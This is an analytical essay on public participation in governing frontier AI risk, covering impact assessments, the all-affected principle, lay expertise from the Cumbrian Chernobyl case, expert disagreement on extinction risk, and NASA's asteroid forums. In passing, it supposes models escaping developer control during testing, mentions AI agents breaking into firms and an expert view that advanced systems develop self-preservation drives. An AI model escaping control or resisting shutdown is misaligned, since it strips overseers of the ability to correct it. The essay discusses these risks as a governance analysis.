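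Both exercises went wrong partly because the people who designed each method had already decided which effects to count. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that this happens in every impact assessment. The paper distinguishes harms, which people suffer, from impacts, which are measures that stand in for harms. An environmental assessor, for example, estimates how much a project will change the amount of a pollutant in a river, but does not directly measure whether people nearby fall ill, lose crops or stop swimming there. The paper calls impacts "constructed" because people had to agree on what to measure and who would answer for it, not because impacts are unreal.

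One of Metcalf and colleagues' examples is Facebook in Myanmar. In 2018 the company worked with a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effects on human rights during the country's conflict. The firm organised its findings around a standard list of rights. Under the right to security, it noted that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the report mentioned genocide twice but left out the flight of 650,000 Rohingya to Bangladesh, a crisis in which critics accused Facebook of playing a key role. Facebook removed a number of military accounts, but it chose which findings to act on, and no outside body could order it to do more.

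Their other main case is a tool that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would report the same child again and whether officials would take the child into care. These outcomes differ from abuse itself and depend on how neighbours and officials have treated families in the past, so the tool could reproduce their prejudices while appearing to measure danger to children.

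These cases point to a circular problem that Metcalf and colleagues call the assessor's regress. To know whether an assessment has covered all the important harms, you need a list of those harms, which the assessment was supposed to provide. They propose resolving this through agreement among people with different knowledge, including regulators, developers, independent investigators and affected communities. They also want a body with the authority to demand changes.

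Canada's form is open to this criticism. The Secretariat chose the questions and departments answer them, which helps explain how an assessment could overlook the harm that waiting does to visa applicants. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes the AIA as a self-assessment tool and contrasts it with proposals under which developers would submit their assessments to a government agency. The EU Code is closer to those proposals because a company has to justify itself to the AI Office.

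The Code does worse on the choice of measures, because companies must base their risk tiers on measurable capabilities. A score on a virology test then becomes a proxy for deaths in an epidemic, even though the test doesn't cover several steps between the two, such as whether the user could obtain the materials and whether hospitals could cope. A company can therefore measure a model's capabilities accurately and still misjudge the danger.

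Broad agreement may not solve this. Metcalf and colleagues themselves cite lead exposure limits that regulators once considered safe but that later research linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children. Consulting parents might not have helped, because they could not see the damage either. Affected people can object that an assessment ignores an outcome they care about, but they usually can't confirm that a laboratory test predicts a disaster nobody has seen. The argument is therefore a stronger case for involving the public in choosing which outcomes matter than for involving them in checking the tests.

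### Who is affected by a frontier model?

Metcalf and colleagues' solution also depends on finding the affected communities. The all-affected principle seems to offer a rule for finding them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of the principle's appeal to its simplicity.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin showed that the rule is much more demanding than it looks. A group cannot vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote. Affected interests are a natural way to settle membership, but who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who votes. To escape this circle, Goodin includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

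Goodin did not think this practical, and considered alternatives such as limiting what a group may do to outsiders or making it compensate them. Compensation is a poor fit for AI catastrophes because the damage could exceed the developer's assets. Limits on what a developer may do fit better, though somebody still has to set them. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin also argues that an ideal democracy could give everyone the vote but should still limit what they vote on.

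Goodin's conclusion seems excessive for the closure of a village school, but more reasonable for a model that people can use or misuse almost anywhere.

Other theorists prefer a narrower rule. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) describes the principle's basic intuition as wanting a say in decisions that significantly affect one's life. The word "significantly" excludes many trivial claims, but it's hard to apply to a small chance of a catastrophe. A one-in-a-million risk of death would hardly change one person's plans, but if all eight billion people faced it, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. Deciding whether that is significant is close to deciding how much risk is tolerable, which is the question people would be consulted about.

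Another proposal gives a say only to people whom a law or government can coerce. That would entitle Europeans to influence the AI Act. But if criminals used an American model to attack a hospital in Nairobi, the patients would have had no right to influence how the developer or the US government controlled the model.

Influence could also vary with what each person has at stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that weights each person's vote on a decision in proportion to how much it affects their interests compared with other people's. For a railway, this would favour people living beside the line, but for a frontier model it could perversely favour the developer's shareholders. A catastrophe might threaten everyone's life about equally, but the shareholders would also have a lot of money at stake in the release, so their votes would carry more weight than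 most people's.

Under an alternative that Angell and Huseby attribute to Goodin and Tanasoca, everyone gets the same total voting power and can divide it among decisions as they like. This would stop shareholders from gaining extra votes overall. But people would have to give up influence over schools or hospitals to have more say on AI, and many would reasonably leave remote dangers to others.

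At most, these rules make it hard to defend consulting only the developer's customers or only citizens of the developer's home country, but they don't specify whom to invite. A random sample of the wider population, as in a citizens' assembly, is one practical substitute for asking everyone.

### People who do not exist yet

Goodin's reasoning is hard to limit to people alive today, because a catastrophe or a lasting loss of human control would also affect future generations. Future generations cannot vote or answer a survey now, so someone has to represent them.

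Some governments have created offices to represent future generations. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions and can publish recommendations. The bodies must respond to these but can reject them. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019 because of its cost and environmental damage. Hungary gave a similar office stronger powers in 2008, then merged it into the general ombudsman's office a few years later. A government can easily weaken such an office because the people it represents do not yet exist.

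Representing future people is also difficult in principle. If humanity died out, they would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be harmed by not being born. Even a smaller disaster would change who had children together, so the people born afterwards would be different individuals from those who would have been born without it.

A spokesperson for future people would not know what they wanted. Future people would presumably want to avoid a catastrophe, but they might also want the medicines that faster AI development could bring. Giving their representatives votes is risky because future people can't replace one who misrepresents them, the way residents can replace a councillor. It seems more reasonable to require developers to describe any irreversible effects, as US agencies must in an environmental impact statement, and to have someone independent question their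 account.

### Participation by domain

Foundation models are general-purpose models that others can adapt to particular tasks, and frontier models are the most capable of them. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for almost universal use. They call this limit the "participatory ceiling".

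They reviewed existing attempts, including paying people to rank a model's answers, asking the public to help write its rules, and inviting outside specialists to look for its weaknesses. They placed each on a scale from consultation, through inclusion and collaboration, to ownership. Most reached inclusion at best, meaning people could discuss particular design choices but the developer kept control. In one Anthropic exercise, about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model and could propose their own. The company's staff then selected those with high agreement over more controversial ones. Participants had no say in whether or how the company should release the model.

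The explanation is partly commercial. Companies answer to shareholders, often aren't liable for what customers do with a model, and risk criticism when they let outsiders in. But Suresh and colleagues think a university, a government or an open-source project would face much the same difficulty, because any central developer is far from where people will use the model. In their example, a high-school teacher might struggle to say whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, but could say a great deal about an AI tutor in their own classroom.

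They therefore propose three layers of participation. The "foundation" is the general model. The "subfloor" sits above it and covers a field such as health care or banking, where organisations outside the company develop shared data, tests and rules. The "surface" is one use in one place.

In their health care example, clinics want software that listens to appointments and writes notes. Patients' organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and identify dangers to test for, such as errors that would affect Black mothers. They use this material to improve and audit a shared speech model. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use the software. This way, clinics don't have to repeat the general checks, and the patients' organisations don't have to anticipate every clinic's circumstances.

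This arrangement fits the two regimes well. The AIA applies at the surface, where there are clients and a decision, and the EU Code applies at the foundation. Neither provides much at the level of a field, where hospitals could compare problems that none of them would notice alone. Such comparisons would also help with the fifty separate AIAs on a single model.

The proposal is still mostly untested. Suresh and colleagues' three case studies are hypothetical, though they are based on real organisations and discussions with experts. Refusal may also be harder in practice. Sharvari Bondre, in an essay for a Munich institute on AI ethics, points out that projects are usually funded and scheduled on the assumption that they will deliver some technology, so participants struggle to conclude that nobody should build it.

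The more serious gap concerns catastrophic risks. The EU Code requires every company to assess four of them, and choosing participants by their field of work would probably help most with cyberattacks. Nurses and water engineers know which failures would hurt people first, and they could prepare for them. Election officials could do something similar for large-scale manipulation.

Such an assessment would do much less about weapons or loss of control. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would use the general model directly, or a stolen copy of it. Patients who refused a clinic's note-taking software would be just as exposed to the pathogen. A model might also escape its developer's control during testing, before any hospital or bank had adopted it. And if hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on one model that failed everywhere at once, part of the danger would come from the failures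 happening together, which no single field would be responsible for.

Suresh and colleagues concentrate on existing harms because they worry that asking marginalised communities to speculate about distant dangers uses up their time and leaves them frustrated. That concern is fair, but this focus leaves decisions about distant dangers at the foundation layer, where the researchers think the public has the least power. They want developers to respond to demands from the other layers, but they don't explain what would make a developer respond to a demand to delay a release.

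### Communities near data centres

Frontier AI already affects some communities that are easy to identify, including the workers who label training data and the artists whose work companies have used without permission. The clearest case is people who live near the data centres where companies train and run their models, because they can point to a specific site, water supply and electricity bill.

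IHRB reports that residents near data centres often feel consulted but not heard. It also says that technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep figures on individual data centres' energy and water use from residents, researchers and journalists. Without those figures, residents can hardly check a company's claims. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, which are enforceable contracts in which a developer commits to things like environmental protection and local jobs. It acknowledges that these work best for communities that already have some bargaining power.

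According to IHRB, some American lawmakers have proposed a federal moratorium on certain new data centres until their effects on the environment and local communities have been assessed. A moratorium would stop construction, at least temporarily, which a comment period or an advisory council cannot do.

A permit dispute in Memphis, Tennessee, shows the limits of local power over a data centre. In 2024 xAI began running a large data centre there, powered partly by gas turbines that had no air permit. Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood nearby that was already heavily polluted by industry, objected to the fumes, and many spoke at a public hearing in April 2025. In July the county health department approved 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. Within a week, xAI's chatbot Grok was posting praise for Hitler on X. The health department could regulate the turbines' exhaust,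 but it had no authority over what the model said or could do.

Even if Memphis had refused the permit, xAI could have looked for power elsewhere. A company can train a model in one state, run it in another, and serve users on other continents. Blocking a data centre protects the people beside it from noise and pollution, but does not make the model any safer for the rest of the world.

Residents' interests also differ from those of everyone else the model might harm. A town could reasonably accept a data centre in return for lower taxes and a new school, and its residents would have no particular reason to ask about biological weapons. Their consent would settle how the town used its land and water, but it could not replace the consent of people elsewhere.

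If enough towns refused data centres, they could slow frontier development by making computing power scarcer. This influence would be crude, because the refusals would also hold up data centres for hospital records and online shopping, and the scarcity would affect careful and careless developers alike. Opposition to a construction project also does not show what residents think about catastrophic risk.

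## What can people without technical expertise contribute on risks nobody has experienced?

Deciding what to do about a risk involves noticing that a harm could happen, estimating how likely it is, and judging whether that much risk is acceptable. People debating public participation often treat these three tasks as one. A hospital porter may know that the wards keep no paper copies of patients' drug charts, have no idea how likely a cyberattack is, and still have a reasonable view on whether an AI company should be free to make one more likely.

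For frontier AI, people without technical training have the strongest claim to a say in deciding which risks are acceptable, and the weakest in estimating how likely they are. They can help notice hazards only if the harm would come about through something they know well.

### What the sheep farmers knew

The best-known evidence that local people can correct scientists comes from Cumbria, in north-west England, where rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on hill farms in May 1986. Sociologist Brian Wynne's 1992 study *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, based on interviews with the farmers, describes how the official advice went wrong.

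Government scientists first said the fallout would have no effect. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks, then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, which bind caesium and keep plants from absorbing it. The fells have acid, peaty soils, where grass roots can still absorb caesium, so the lambs kept eating it.

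The farmers were right about several practical matters. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, researchers spread it on hillside plots and fenced sheep in. The farmers warned that hill sheep, which normally roam, would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The researchers ignored them, then quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there was very little of it, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

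Scientists, not the farmers, found the mistake about the soil over the next two years, because contamination stayed high and they had to explain why. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known all along and had warned the government, so listening to a wider range of specialists might have been enough to catch the mistake.

The farmers were also only partly right about where the caesium came from. Many blamed the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes pointed clearly to Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of it came from there. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield. When farmers asked for pre-1986 measurements from the high fells, the ministry could not produce any. This may have been their most useful question about the science, because it exposed a gap in the evidence behind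 a confident claim and took no knowledge of isotopes to ask.

In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of a book modelled on Wynne's study, the reviewer complained that local people had great difficulty understanding the science. That may well be true, but the bentonite warning depended on the farmers' knowledge of sheep.

### Who could play that part for AI?

The farmers had never lived through a long ban on selling their lambs, but they understood the farming that the fallout and the official remedies would disrupt. People can have that kind of knowledge before a catastrophe happens, so the case is more relevant to AI than it first appears.

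People who work in hospitals, waterworks and public offices could help plan for emergencies as well as predict the damage from a cyberattack. Suppose a developer plans to switch off a model at an hour's notice if it proves dangerous. Staff in a benefits office that depends on the model could say which payments would stop, and whether managers would press the developer to keep it running. Without this information, the developer might rely on a shutdown that its customers would resist.

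For the risk of a model escaping control inside a company, the nearest equivalent to the farmers would be people who work with such models every day, such as contractors who label training data, or security staff at the firms that AI agents broke into in 2026. They might notice odd behaviour that formal tests don't cover. Many of them have technical skills but little standing with decision-makers, and they would probably share more through a safe way to report problems than at a public meeting. The general public sees far less of what happens inside a laboratory, and nobody, including experts, has experienced a permanent loss of human control.

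### Who counts as an expert

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, use the Cumbrian case both to support participation and to limit it. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. The farmers were experts without certificates, and people like them form small specialist groups. By this reasoning, a Cumbrian shopkeeper was no more qualified to redesign the bentonite experiment than any other member of the public. The same applies to most scientists, because Collins and Evans place them with the general public on matters outside their own specialism.

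Researchers had shown that people without formal credentials sometimes know things that scientists don't, but had given no reason to limit who takes part in technical decisions. Collins and Evans call this the problem of extension. To solve it, they divide a decision into a technical part, open to anyone with relevant specialist experience, and a political part, in which everyone with a stake has a right to take part.

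They also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a useful conversation with the people who do it. The government scientists needed only enough interactional expertise to learn from the farmers. If the scientists lacked it, somebody who understood both sides could have spoken for the farmers. AIDS activists in the United States learned the language of clinical trials so that they could speak for patients in this way. However, *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper in the same line of work, holds that interactional expertise is only rarely relevant when citizens want to intervene in the technical part. A panel that has spent two weekends learning about AI evaluations should therefore not expect to overrule the testers.

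Most people can still do what Collins and Evans call discrimination, which means judging a claim by what they know about its source. They can consider whether an organisation has been wrong or evasive before, and whether the claim serves its interests. The farmers doubted official reassurances partly because the authorities had been secretive about the 1957 fire. Similarly, someone who could not mark a virology test can notice that an AI company has dropped an earlier promise. This helps people decide how far to trust an estimate, though it does not give them a better one.

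A critic in American Scientist pointed out that the scheme makes sense when one specialism is plainly relevant, but works less well when several compete. In a court case involving the drug company Merrell Dow, judges had to decide which of epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and statistical reviews should count. This matters for AI because machine learning, computer security, virology and forecasting are all arguably relevant to AI catastrophe, and their practitioners disagree.

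### How far the experts disagree

Some well-known researchers put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe close to zero, and at least one puts it at 99%. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with postgraduate or professional experience in AI. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners could always switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

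The two groups had also read different things. About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is a basic idea in AI safety research that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Reading about the risk may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about it. Only about 10% of those invited replied, so the survey is better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how common they are.

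Discussion does not seem to close the gap. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

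Individual experts are unsure too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A regulator who consulted a single adviser would miss much of that variation.

### How the public's forecasts compare

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had asked both its participants and 912 college graduates about human extinction caused by AI. They later showed the graduates examples such as the chance of dying from lightning and asked them again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X".

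| Median forecast | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI harm event by 2050 (2026 survey) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| The same extinction question, answered as odds | – | – | 1 in 30 million |

The public was less worried than the specialists about the smaller event. Its estimate of extinction risk was close to theirs until the organisers changed the format, after which it fell by a factor of 600,000. Other surveys show a similar pattern. Rethink Priorities found that US respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. These numbers mostly show that people had no settled estimate.

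Nobody seems to have published the same odds test on specialists. They have usually thought about the question before, so the effect would probably be smaller, but even a much smaller effect could greatly change a 3% estimate. Beard (2020) found that existential risk researchers often rely on estimates made with poor versions of the available methods, even when better versions exist.

### Would a more diverse group do better?

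The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large, inclusive groups can be expected to make better decisions than a few clever people. If she is right, disagreement among experts is a reason to include non-experts in the decisions.

Part of her case comes from a model by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. It treats problem-solving as a search for the highest point in a foggy landscape, where each person has a few rules for where to look next. The best searchers tend to use similar rules and get stuck on the same hill. Members of a more mixed group get stuck in different places, so when one person can go no further, another can.

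The other part is about averaging. For any set of guesses:

squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the guesses

Averaging people's guesses cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors they share. Suppose a cyberattack will close a hospital for 10 days, and two people guess 6 and 16. Their squared errors, 16 and 36, average 26, and the variance of their guesses is 25, so their average guess of 11 has a squared error of 26 − 25 = 1. If they had guessed 16 and 18, the variance would have been only 1, and the squared error of their average would have been 49.

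Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, rely on Landemore's argument to claim that a more diverse field would predict the mechanisms of extinction more accurately. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page had built their conclusion into their assumptions. One of those assumptions is that everyone recognises a better answer once somebody finds it. This is plausible for a broken machine, because people can see whether the repair works. It fails for AI catastrophe, where both sides of the tournament still thought they had the better answer after four months of argument.

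Shared errors are also a problem. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by then, and adding more people who expected slow progress would not have made the forecasts more accurate.

Landemore could fairly reply that her claim is about political decisions over the long run, and that including many perspectives is prudent because nobody knows in advance which will matter. That is a good reason to choose a varied panel of forecasters, but it does not show that people chosen by lot can estimate the chance of a pandemic.

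The direct evidence on accuracy is also discouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that on the 38 questions that now have known answers, educated members of the public did about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile. Combining participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

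However, the specialists did no better than superforecasters, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these short-term questions was also not correlated with any particular view of long-term risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on long-term forecasts comes too slowly for tournaments to work well. So no group has proven expertise in estimating the probability of AI catastrophe, but there is no good reason to think that a public vote would produce a reliable estimate. It seems better to pool forecasts from people with different backgrounds and publish the full range.

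### Judging what is acceptable

Suppose specialists agreed that a model would raise the yearly chance of a severe epidemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 and also speed up the search for new medicines. Whether to accept that exchange would depend on how people weigh cures against deaths, who would get the medicines, and whether those at risk have agreed to it. The specialists could not answer these questions from their training. They may also weigh the benefits differently from everyone else. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

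Technical work also involves value judgements. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make one whenever they decide how much evidence is enough. An evaluator who demands strong proof before calling a model dangerous will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Collins and Evans's line between the technical and political parts is therefore less clear than it looks, and the public has a claim to be heard on safety margins as well as on the final limit.

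This argument refutes the idea that companies may set the limit because they understand the technology, but it leaves open who should set it instead. An elected legislature, for example, could do so without holding any public meetings.

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed a way to combine the two kinds of work in its 1996 report *Understanding Risk*. Agencies had usually let scientists finish an assessment and then summarise it for everyone else. The Council's committee thought this often produced good answers to questions that the people affected were not asking. It proposed alternating between analysis, which specialists carry out to professional standards, and deliberation, in which officials, specialists and affected people discuss the problem. These groups first discuss what to study. The results of the analysis inform their next discussion,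 which may lead the specialists to study something else. The committee thought the effort should match what was at stake, and did not want this process for every routine decision.

Something like this eventually happened in Cumbria, where farmers began helping to monitor their sheep and discussing the results, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026). In 1997 specialists proposed alternatives to the restrictions. Farmers and other groups rejected many of these alternatives, partly to protect upland lamb's image as an organic product, a concern that caesium measurements could not have revealed.

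Later, the Food Standards Agency calculated that if it lifted the restrictions, the most exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, compared with a usual reference level of 1 millisievert. Farmers, unions, officials and radiation specialists discussed the findings at a workshop. After a public consultation, the agency ended the last restrictions in June 2012, 26 years after the accident. The people with the most to say in a deliberation are not always those who carry the risk. In this case, consumers would bear whatever risk remained, but Nisbet does not list a consumer group among those at the workshop.

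The Cumbrian workshop could start from measured doses, but a deliberation on AI would have to start from estimates as far apart as the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. People could still make conditional judgements, such as accepting a release if the sceptics were right and refusing it if the concerned group were. They might then say what evidence they would want before letting the developer proceed while the risk was still disputed.

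### How stable are people's judgements?

Psychologists have given reasons to be careful with non-experts' judgments of risk. In research that Paul Slovic summarised in 1987, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. Experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year. Non-experts gave weight to whether a hazard was new, involuntary, hard to control or capable of killing many people at once.

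Laypeople rated risks differently from experts because they were using a broader idea of risk. When researchers asked them to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were much closer to the experts' figures, so the difference in ratings is not good evidence of ignorance. Slovic thought many of their concerns were legitimate, and there seems to be no good reason for decisions about frontier AI to ignore whether people can control a risk or have consented to it. His findings support giving the public a say in which risks to tolerate, though critics of participation sometimes cite them against it.

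Other judgments people make about risk are harder to defend. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a hypothetical disease that threatened 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certainty of saving 200 people to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. Slovic and colleagues found that people valued saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp less when the camp was larger. People may therefore respond too weakly to the difference between a catastrophe that kills a million people and one that kills a billion.

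People have the most trouble judging very small probabilities. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that people would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues reported in 2001 that people judging a chemical plant could hardly distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10 million unless they had detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers.

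A survey that asked what yearly probability of catastrophe people would tolerate would therefore produce a number that nobody should use. Researchers would learn more by giving people time and familiar comparisons, asking the question in several forms, and keeping only the judgements that stay consistent. Experts need similar precautions. Doctors in another study changed their preference between surgery and radiotherapy when researchers gave them death rates instead of survival rates. The executives who now set risk limits for frontier models presumably have the same weaknesses, as well as a commercial interest in where those limits are set.

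### Does a narrow field study the wrong risks?

All three tasks arise in a dispute among people who study catastrophic risk. Cremer and Kemp started it in 2021 with the first version of *Democratising Risk*, where they argued that a small and unusual group had shaped the field. The field's main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, very rich donors paid for much of the work, and analytic philosophers held many of the senior positions.

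Cremer and Kemp were most concerned about the values of existential risk research. Its most influential authors believed that technology could produce beings with far better lives than ours, that the best future was the one with the most total well-being, and that the amount of well-being at stake in the future could outweigh the interests of people alive now. On that view, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp thought few people would agree with this view, though they admitted there was little survey evidence.

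These values affect what the field recommends. Cremer and Kemp point out that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next century, yet favours research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping it. People who see a lack of technological progress as a disaster have a reason not to consider a pause seriously. Cremer and Kemp also thought the field paid too much attention to dangers for which someone could describe every step to extinction, and too little to dangers such as climate change that would act through many smaller failures. They wanted researchers to keep estimates of extinction separate from views about the ideal future, and to submit policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and a wider group of citizens. In *Scaling Laws*, Landemore (2026) discusses her proposal for global deliberation on AI.

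One reply is that scholars should be free to explore unpopular ideas because they don't make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that these scholars were already advising governments and intended to do so. That seems right, and the reply has weakened as laws have adopted the methods of a few AI companies.

Another reply is that people can worry about AI without holding these philosophical views. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify far more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now provide, even counting only people alive today. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost any moral theory condemns human extinction. The disagreement is about what else counts as a catastrophe and what people should give up to avoid one.

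The makeup of the AI risk field is also weak evidence that its fears are wrong. Superforecasters mostly come from outside the field, and in the 2022 tournament they still gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The AI specialists gave 12%. The specialists' shared assumptions may explain part of that difference, but so may their greater knowledge, and the forecasts cannot show which.

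Cremer and Kemp's claim that democracy works as a safety catch needs more support. They note that voters have little appetite for using nuclear weapons and often want stronger action on climate change. They also warn that governments use emergencies to take excessive powers, citing the US Patriot Act, adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But an elected Congress passed it by large majorities. Fear can make voters as hasty as elites, so an assembly called in the middle of an AI emergency might not restrain anyone.

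The criticism of the field is most convincing when it concerns which outcomes and remedies get studied. A more varied group would probably not estimate the chance that a model escapes control more accurately, but it might ask much earlier what people would lose from a two-year delay, and who would lose it.

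## What happened when the public deliberated on other uncertain or global technologies?

People without technical training have deliberated on asteroid impacts, genetically modified crops, artificial cooling of the climate, global climate policy and nuclear waste. They handled the technical material reasonably well, but probabilities less well. Their views had the most influence where an organisation had agreed in advance not to proceed without consulting people or getting their consent.

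### Lay people and asteroids

In November 2014, NASA asked 186 people in Phoenix and Boston how it should find and stop dangerous asteroids, which is the closest precedent for consulting the public about a rare global catastrophe. ECAST, a network of universities, science museums and policy researchers, ran a day-long forum in each city. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015) reported the results in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*.

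ECAST tried to recruit participants who matched each state's population, and gave low priority to space enthusiasts because NASA already knew their views. It still recruited too many graduates and too few conservatives, who made up about 12% of participants compared with 40% of Americans. Participants read briefing papers in advance, then sat in groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator. They could send questions to NASA specialists, whose answers appeared on a screen for everyone to see. Surveys before and after the forums showed significant changes on nine of eleven measures of interest and knowledge. Attitudes shifted on five of fifteen measures, and one of these shifts was towards more international cooperation.

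The first session offered three ways to detect asteroids. NASA could keep its existing ground telescopes for $10–20 million a year, expand the ground network for $50 million a year, or launch space telescopes at several hundred million dollars each. About 88% of participants chose the space telescopes. Most groups mentioned cost in their written plans, but only three of the 27 groups questioned where the money would come from or whether there would be enough. Nobody had asked participants what NASA should give up in exchange, so the vote is weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. A forum on AI would have the same problem if it asked how safe models should be without explaining what might be lost through delay. The trade-off did come up when ECAST's organisers repeated the exercise with Washington policy specialists. According to CSPO's *How the Public Can Inform Science and Technology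 Policy*, some of them questioned spending anything on planetary defence when climate change was also a problem.

Participants then worked through ten impact scenarios. They could prepare people on the ground, ram the asteroid with a spacecraft, tow it slowly off course using a spacecraft's gravity, or set off a nuclear explosion. They chose the nuclear option most often, though many did so reluctantly. Tomblin and colleagues found 28 kinds of concern in the written reasons for one set of scenarios, and 18 of these went beyond the briefing material. For example, some participants worried that a launch might fail with a nuclear device on board.

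Participants handled probabilities less well. One person wrote that a lower chance of impact made their strategy "even more certain". About 41% chose the nuclear option for a small asteroid with a 25% chance of hitting Earth, and 39% chose it for a "planet-killer" with a 10% chance. The planet-killer's expected death toll was far higher, though the longer warning time left more alternatives. These answers are another reason not to ask a public forum for a numerical limit on AI risk.

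Participants also had to say who should be in charge, and could name more than one body. About 35% included private industry when they discussed detection, but only 10% did so after considering an impact four years away. One participant recalled her table's fear that a company would ask the Earth, "how much is it worth to you?" Support for private industry rose back to 30% for a planet-killer 20 years away, so people did not reject it outright. The forums dealt with a natural danger, whereas AI companies help create the danger they assess. That would presumably make people warier of leaving them in charge, but the forums did not test this.

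#### What NASA did with the results

NASA was also about to choose between two designs for its Asteroid Redirect Mission, which would bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. Option A would capture a whole small asteroid, and Option B would pick up a boulder from a larger one. NASA asked ECAST to hold the forums earlier so that the results would arrive before the decision. Participants preferred Option B by 76% to 24%, partly because they thought it would help more with planetary defence. NASA chose Option B in March 2015, as Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its asteroid initiative* reports.

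In *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, Farooque and Kessler (2023), who led the project for ECAST and NASA respectively, claim only modest influence for it. NASA's decision criteria did not include the results, though the agency's leaders asked for a summary. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, said that public support was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". But Johnson had also expected people to choose Option B, which NASA's specialists considered the logical choice. Because participants did choose it, the forums' influence is harder to judge than if they had chosen Option A.

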